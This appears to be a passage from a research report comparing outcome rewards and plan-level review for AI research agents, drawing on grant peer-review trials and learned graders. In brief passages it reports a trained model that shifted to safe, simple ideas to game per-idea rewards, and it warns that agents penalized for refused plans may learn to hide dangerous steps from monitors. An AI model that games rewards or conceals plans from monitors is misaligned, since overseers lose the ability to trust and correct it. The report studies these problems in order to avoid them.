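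The team first used the results to search for better ideas, without training the models that proposed them. After each round, the model received earlier ideas and their results, and proposed variations on the successful ones as well as new ideas. Within ten rounds, the best mathematics score rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% in a Stanford course. The best training time fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. Search also did better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon leveled off.

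The team then used the results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller model. In each training step, they tested 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the other task. The average mathematics score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score in each step showed no clear upward trend.

The average score rose because the model learned to avoid ideas that were likely to fail. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model soon reasoned less and proposed simpler changes. In the training-time task, two easy ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

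A rough calculation suggests that fewer failures could explain the whole nine-point improvement, from 25.3% to 34.3%. In the earlier searches, ideas on the mathematics task scored about 45% on average. If Qwen's working ideas also averaged about 45% throughout, the share of its ideas that ran rose from about 56% to about 76%.

Manso's theory predicts this behavior from researchers when early failure is punished. Because every failed program scores zero, a promising idea with a coding error gets the same reward as the worst possible idea. Each idea is also rewarded separately, so 128 safe improvements earn more than one breakthrough and 127 failures, even though researchers would usually prefer the breakthrough. The team briefly tried penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, but saw no clear gains and stopped early.

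Search avoids this problem because it keeps the best ideas regardless of the average result. A failed experiment uses computing time but doesn't make the model less likely to try something equally ambitious in the next round. When a few results matter most, developers may therefore do better to use results to guide a search than to train the agent on every result.

### Matching the reward to the work

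If noise were the only concern, plan-level rewards would nearly always be better for expensive work. Even if plan scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with results, an agent would need only about 41 of them for each measurement like those the agents made themselves in Zheng and colleagues' study. A nine-hour run can easily cost more than writing and judging 41 plans. The main reason to reward real results instead is therefore bias in the plan scores.

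The table matches rewards to common conditions. These matches are judgments based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared all these designs on the same task.

| Conditions | Most suitable reward |
|---|---|
| Runs are cheap and harmless, and the measure is hard to cheat | Measured results |
| Runs are expensive but harmless, and graders predict fairly well | Predicted results, with real runs to correct them |
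| Each result is rare and mostly luck | A sound plan, carried out as agreed |
| A few large successes matter most | The best results over a long period, with little penalty for failures |
| A mistake could do lasting harm, and the overseer understands each step | Approval of each step, without credit for later rewards |

Many tasks meet more than one of these conditions. A drug trial is expensive, its result depends partly on luck, and a bad trial can injure people. Reviewers should judge the design before the trial starts and be able to stop it. Results should count only after enough trials to average out the luck.

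A company can also block a dangerous plan without training the agent to avoid refusals. If it penalizes the agent for every refused plan and still rewards the final result, the agent may learn to hide the dangerous part, as the loan model hid nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

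None of these rewards works well when a mistake could do lasting harm and nobody can foresee what a step will lead to. With outcome rewards, the agent would have to cause the harm before learning from it, and with approval, it would be rewarded for matching the overseer's guesses. It is safer to limit the agent to small, reversible tests until the results show how well the overseer can predict outcomes.

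## Which review procedures make judgments of plans more useful?

The most promising procedures use real results, from small pilots, graders trained on the results of past experiments, and records that compare forecasts with outcomes. Training reviewers and having them discuss proposals mainly increases agreement, which helps only to the extent that their shared opinion predicts outcomes.

### More graders and better-trained graders

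The simplest way to reduce noise is to average scores from more independent graders, although the errors they share limit the benefit. Figures in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) suggest that extra graders can cost little. In 2017 and 2018, Norway's Foundation Dam paid reviewers 220 kroner per proposal and funded about one applicant in four, with an average grant of 752,000 kroner. Increasing first-round reviews from three to ten per proposal would have raised reviewers' fees from about 0.4% to 1.2% of the money awarded. Finding enough reviewers would have been harder than paying them, because each was already reading about 70 proposals a year.

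Applicants can also review one another. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* describes a British trial of this in one funding competition. The trial saved administrative time and sped up decisions, but 66% of the people surveyed strongly doubted that the approach would give them suitable reviewers.

Another common remedy is to score each criterion before giving an overall score. This adds information only if reviewers judge each criterion independently, and Pina and colleagues found signs that they form an overall opinion first. The Foundation Dam's reviewers scored 13 criteria as well as the whole proposal, yet the average of three overall scores had an ICC of only 0.33 in 2017 and 0.43 in 2018. A stricter version gives each criterion to a different grader. This is expensive with human graders, but language models can easily judge each criterion without seeing the other scores.

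The Foundation Dam also tested whether feedback makes reviewers agree more. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two groups. The 19 reviewers in one group received two reports comparing their own scores with the whole committee's, and they could still change their scores after the second. The other 23 received one report about the committee in general. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general feedback. The difference between these improvements could easily be due to chance.

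Both groups received feedback, so their improvement may have come from another year's experience. The trial was also small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the result fits the later study of four Norwegian funders. The reports mainly showed reviewers whether they were harsh or lenient, and in that study, correcting for each reviewer's leniency reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

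Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, found a much larger effect from an 11-minute video about NIH's nine-point scale. They randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch the video or not, then asked them to score four short descriptions of proposals, such as one that was strong but had numerous minor weaknesses. Those who watched it chose the official score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their agreement (ICC) was 0.89 instead of 0.61. However, the professors didn't read any actual proposals, and the descriptions came word for word from the NIH scoring guide that the video had just explained.

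Teaching graders to use a scale consistently improves their predictions only if they already have some foresight that their inconsistent scoring was hiding. Suppose two graders notice that an agent plans to train an image classifier on only 500 pictures. After watching the training video, both call this a moderate weakness and give the plan a 5. They agree, but neither knows whether 500 pictures will be enough. Graders can avoid the scale altogether by comparing plans in pairs.

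### Does discussion improve predictions?

Discussion lets a reviewer who has noticed a flaw tell the others, but it changes few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which discussion moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

Discussion can also make a panel's members agree without making the panel's scores more reliable, as happened on the mock NIH panels described earlier. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) report that agreement between the four panels' average scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.23 before the meetings to 0.10 afterward. Alpha for single reviewers before the meetings was 0.08, so the average score of three reviewers who had reached agreement was about as reliable as the score of one working alone.

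Before meeting, two of the panels gave one application an average score of 3.0, on a scale where 1 is best. After discussing it, the three reviewers on the first panel each announced a 4. The chair said that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The other panel's average stayed at 3.0.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. Each panel discussed only the better-scoring half of its applications, so an application that two panels discussed had started with good scores from both. Almost any later change would have moved those scores apart. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both reviewed the same 65 applications. Discussion neither improved nor clearly harmed reliability in that experiment.

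*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested whether discussion improves predictions. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, privately estimated the chance that each of 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. They then discussed their reasons and made new private estimates. After discussion, 254 estimates were more accurate, 121 were less accurate and 250 were unchanged. The average Brier score improved by 0.03, where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

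Part of this gain may have come just from seeing other people's numbers. A group's average is usually more accurate than a typical member's estimate, so people who move toward the average become more accurate even if the average stays the same. A funder that already averages its reviewers' scores wouldn't benefit from this part of the gain. The procedure took about half an hour per finding, or two and a half person-hours for a group of five.

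Copying the order of steps seems sensible because it lets reviewers share facts without pressing them to agree. A more expensive option is to add a second panel that never meets the first. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that using two independent panels made funding decisions more reliable in a randomized trial at Australia's medical research council.

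### Drawing lots among good plans

When plans differ by less than graders can detect, further discussion does little to identify the better ones. Some funders therefore reject the weak proposals and choose at random among the rest, a method called a partial lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

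The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, compared jury selection with a lottery in a program for risky ideas. In each round, a jury decided which of 80 to 120 shortlisted applications were good enough to fund, and picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number at random from all the applications the jury had judged good enough. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group produced publications, and that the groups did not differ in the number of articles or patent applications.

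This suggests that the jury's choice of favorites added little once it had removed the weak applications. But the groups were small, and if each had 60 projects, the comparison would usually miss a true difference of 15 percentage points in the share of projects that led to publications. Publication counts are also weak evidence of whether the jury was better at finding the few exceptional projects.

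Lotteries may attract more applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for its small grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. The academy also reports more awards to researchers of Asian and Black heritage, but it does not yet know how the research will turn out. Reviewers no longer have to rank the applications that pass the check, but they have many more to check.

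A lottery among the top-rated plans gives slightly worse results on average than always running the top-rated one. In the earlier example, a company has ten proposed experiments whose effects on accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the grader's scores correlate with results at 0.35, running the top-rated plan gains an average of 0.54 points over a random choice, while drawing one of the top three gains 0.37. At a correlation of 0.09, the gains are 0.14 and 0.10, a difference of only 0.04 points. But the lottery lets the company try a wider variety of plans, and it reduces the influence of any feature that misleads the grader.

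An ordinary partial lottery still has a sharp threshold. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) give an example with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a 50% chance of winning the other award. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by a point, it enters the draw and its chance rises from zero to a third. In real reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss funder, the researchers found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

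They propose making the chance rise in a straight line with the score, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1:

chance = slope × score + constant.

The constant makes the chances add up to the number of awards. In one of their examples, with a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, plans scoring 0.4 and 0.7 have 20% and 80% chances of an award. A steeper slope makes the outcome depend more on the scores and less on luck.

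An agent can do the equivalent by sampling among its top-rated plans instead of always running the highest-rated one. Softmax sampling, a common rule, makes each plan's chance of being chosen proportional to exp(score / temperature). With scores of 8, 7.5 and 7 and a temperature of 1, the chances are 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of 0.1, the top plan is chosen 99% of the time. Goldberg and colleagues found that their straight-line rule selected higher-scoring proposals than softmax did for the same protection against small changes in scores.

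### Small first stages with a right to stop

Even the most careful review of a plan leaves some uncertainty. Venture investors deal with this by funding a company in stages, so they can stop if the early results are poor. But most public funders award a grant and then leave the scientists to carry out the work.

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, is an exception. Its staff can end a project, or reduce or expand its budget or schedule, according to Goldstein and Kearney (2020). Their paper, *Know when to fold ‘em*, treats these choices as "real options", a finance term for the right to change an investment after learning more. A manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*.

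ARPA-E shows that a public funder can stop projects early, but not that doing so improves results. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues point out that directors at such agencies also design the programs and select the projects. Any success could come from those choices, or from the directors' skill, rather than from their power to stop projects.

A first stage is more useful when it takes fewer resources and better predicts the full result. Suppose each of the company's experiments takes 24 hours, but a one-hour pilot on a small part of the data gives an early indication. The grader's scores again correlate with results at 0.35, and the pilots' errors are unrelated to the grader's. The company pilots all ten plans, combines the pilot results with the scores, and runs only the most promising plan in full.

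| What the company does | Computing time | Average gain over a random plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the top-rated plan | 24 hours | 0.54 points |
| Runs the two top-rated plans and keeps the better one | 48 hours | 0.98 points |
| Pilots all ten, then runs one; pilots correlate with results at 0.6 | 34 hours | 0.99 points |
| Pilots all ten, then runs one; pilots correlate with results at 0.3 | 34 hours | 0.68 points |

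Pilots that predict full runs well are as useful as a second full run and take less than half the time. If the pilots predict poorly, the company gets more from a second full run. It can find out which case applies by checking pilots against the full runs it has already made.

Pilots can also be biased. A change that speeds up early learning will look better after an hour than after a day, while an idea that needs a large dataset may look useless in a small pilot. If the company always stops plans with poor early results, its agent may learn to propose quick improvements. Capecchi needed about four years to get strong evidence for his gene project, so a one-year first stage might have ended it.

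For AI agents, there is direct evidence that pilots help. In Foster and colleagues' tests, the agent captured 70% of the available gain with pilots, compared with 42% without them.

### Graders trained on real results

Running even one program for each decision can take a lot of computation, but a grader trained on past runs can replace many of these runs. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, call such graders World Reward Models. Their grader, ForeCritic, has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs from the collection by Zheng and colleagues. Given a task and two programs, it gives the probability that each would score higher, without writing out reasoning or predicting what the programs would print.

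Lee and colleagues prove that predicting a run in detail can't provide new evidence about which program is better, because the prediction uses only what the model has already read. The best possible direct judgment is therefore at least as accurate as any judgment based on a predicted run. The proof doesn't show which method works better for real models, which are far from perfect and may benefit from reasoning step by step.

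ForeCritic picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 54.5% for the same model before this training. Many of these pairs included a program from the training data. In the 501 pairs where both programs were new, ForeCritic was right 71.5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. That is still 10 percentage points above the 61.5% Zheng and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the full collection, though the two results come from different sets of pairs.

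All 26 tasks in this test also appeared in training, so the test doesn't show how ForeCritic would do on a new kind of problem. Another test used 91 pairs of programs for ten tasks from a different collection, nine of them new to ForeCritic. ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 63.7%, but with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

The team then used ForeCritic in three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, it replaced every run during the search, so the agents ran only the program they submitted, with repairs if it failed. In FOREAGENT, which already made predictions before running programs, ForeCritic replaced the language model that chose among candidates.

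| Agent | Average time per task, before and after | Speedup | Average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 → 725 seconds | 4.4 times | 0.600 → 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 → 497 seconds | 7.5 times | 0.616 → 0.609 |
| FOREAGENT | 4,111 → 884 seconds | 4.7 times | 0.527 → 0.607 |

The time savings are large, but the scores are weaker evidence. Each agent ran only once on each of ten tasks, and the averages combine measures on different scales. On three tasks, a lower score is better, so the average could stay the same even if results improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The speedups also exclude the 33 processor-hours used to train ForeCritic and the computing time needed to run the programs it learned from.

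A fast grader doesn't help if its choices are poor. When the team graded with Jev, a model that was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents' average scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.50.

Choosing the more likely winner can also be the wrong goal. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one program always scores 0.60, while another has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 and otherwise scores zero. The second program wins slightly more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A company that can run only one program should want a grader that predicts average scores. If it can run several and keep the best, the risky program becomes more attractive.

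### Comparing forecasts with results

A grader's stated confidence is useful only if the grader is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the plans it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. ForeCritic was at least 90% confident about 38% of the test pairs, and it was right on 95% of those. On the 28% of pairs where its confidence was below 70%, it was right only about 60% of the time. An agent could therefore save its runs for comparisons where the grader's confidence is low.

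To check a grader's calibration, a company has to record each forecast before the result is known. It can then correct the grader's probabilities the way Yang and colleagues corrected predicted scores. If 60 of 100 plans with a forecast of 80% succeed, the corrected forecast is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With ten plans, the standard error would be about 15 points, so a company shouldn't change its forecasts much after a few surprises.

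Recalibrating a grader's confidence can't make its judgments more accurate. Before it was trained on real results, the model behind ForeCritic was 89% confident on average but right only 54.5% of the time. Rescaling its confidence to match a separate set of results brought its probabilities closer to its actual accuracy, but it still picked the same programs, so its accuracy didn't improve. After rescaling, its confidence never exceeded 60%, which at least gave users a reason not to rely on it.

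The records also need results from plans the grader rated poorly, or reviewers will never find the ones it underrated. Sampling among plans provides some of these results, which also help reviewers estimate the grader's predictive validity more accurately.

Records also go out of date when an agent in training changes its plans, so the company has to keep adding new results. Human reviewers rarely learn how the plans they judged turned out. Even the individual reports in the Norwegian trial compared reviewers' judgments with those of their colleagues, not with the projects' outcomes.

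### What researchers have tested on agents

| Procedure | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI agents or their graders |
|---|---|---|
| More independent graders | Average scores become more reliable | Mostly by analogy |
| Training in how to use a scale | Better agreement on short descriptions | By analogy |
| Discussion followed by private scores | Better predictions of repeated studies | By analogy |
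| Lotteries among good plans | Similar publication rates in one small program | By analogy |
| Pilots with a right to stop | Common in venture investing, and used at ARPA-E | Pilots improved the choice among programs |
| Graders trained on real results | Not applicable | Much faster searches, with similar average scores |
| Recalibration against results | Not tested in the grant trials above | More honest probabilities, and better training when combined with real runs |

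The arithmetic of averaging applies to any graders with independent errors, whether people or models. Applying findings about discussion to models is riskier, because copies of one language model start with no private knowledge to share. They could still contribute different information by reading different sources or running different checks.

Lotteries may be more useful for agents than for funders. A funder may wait years for the results of the proposals it picks by lottery, and by then its reviewers and applicants may have changed. An agent can get results within hours and use them to choose its next experiment. But sampling too widely wastes runs. When Lin and colleagues corrected their predictor during training, running the top-rated proposals worked better than running proposals chosen at random. They didn't test a lottery among only the few top-rated proposals.
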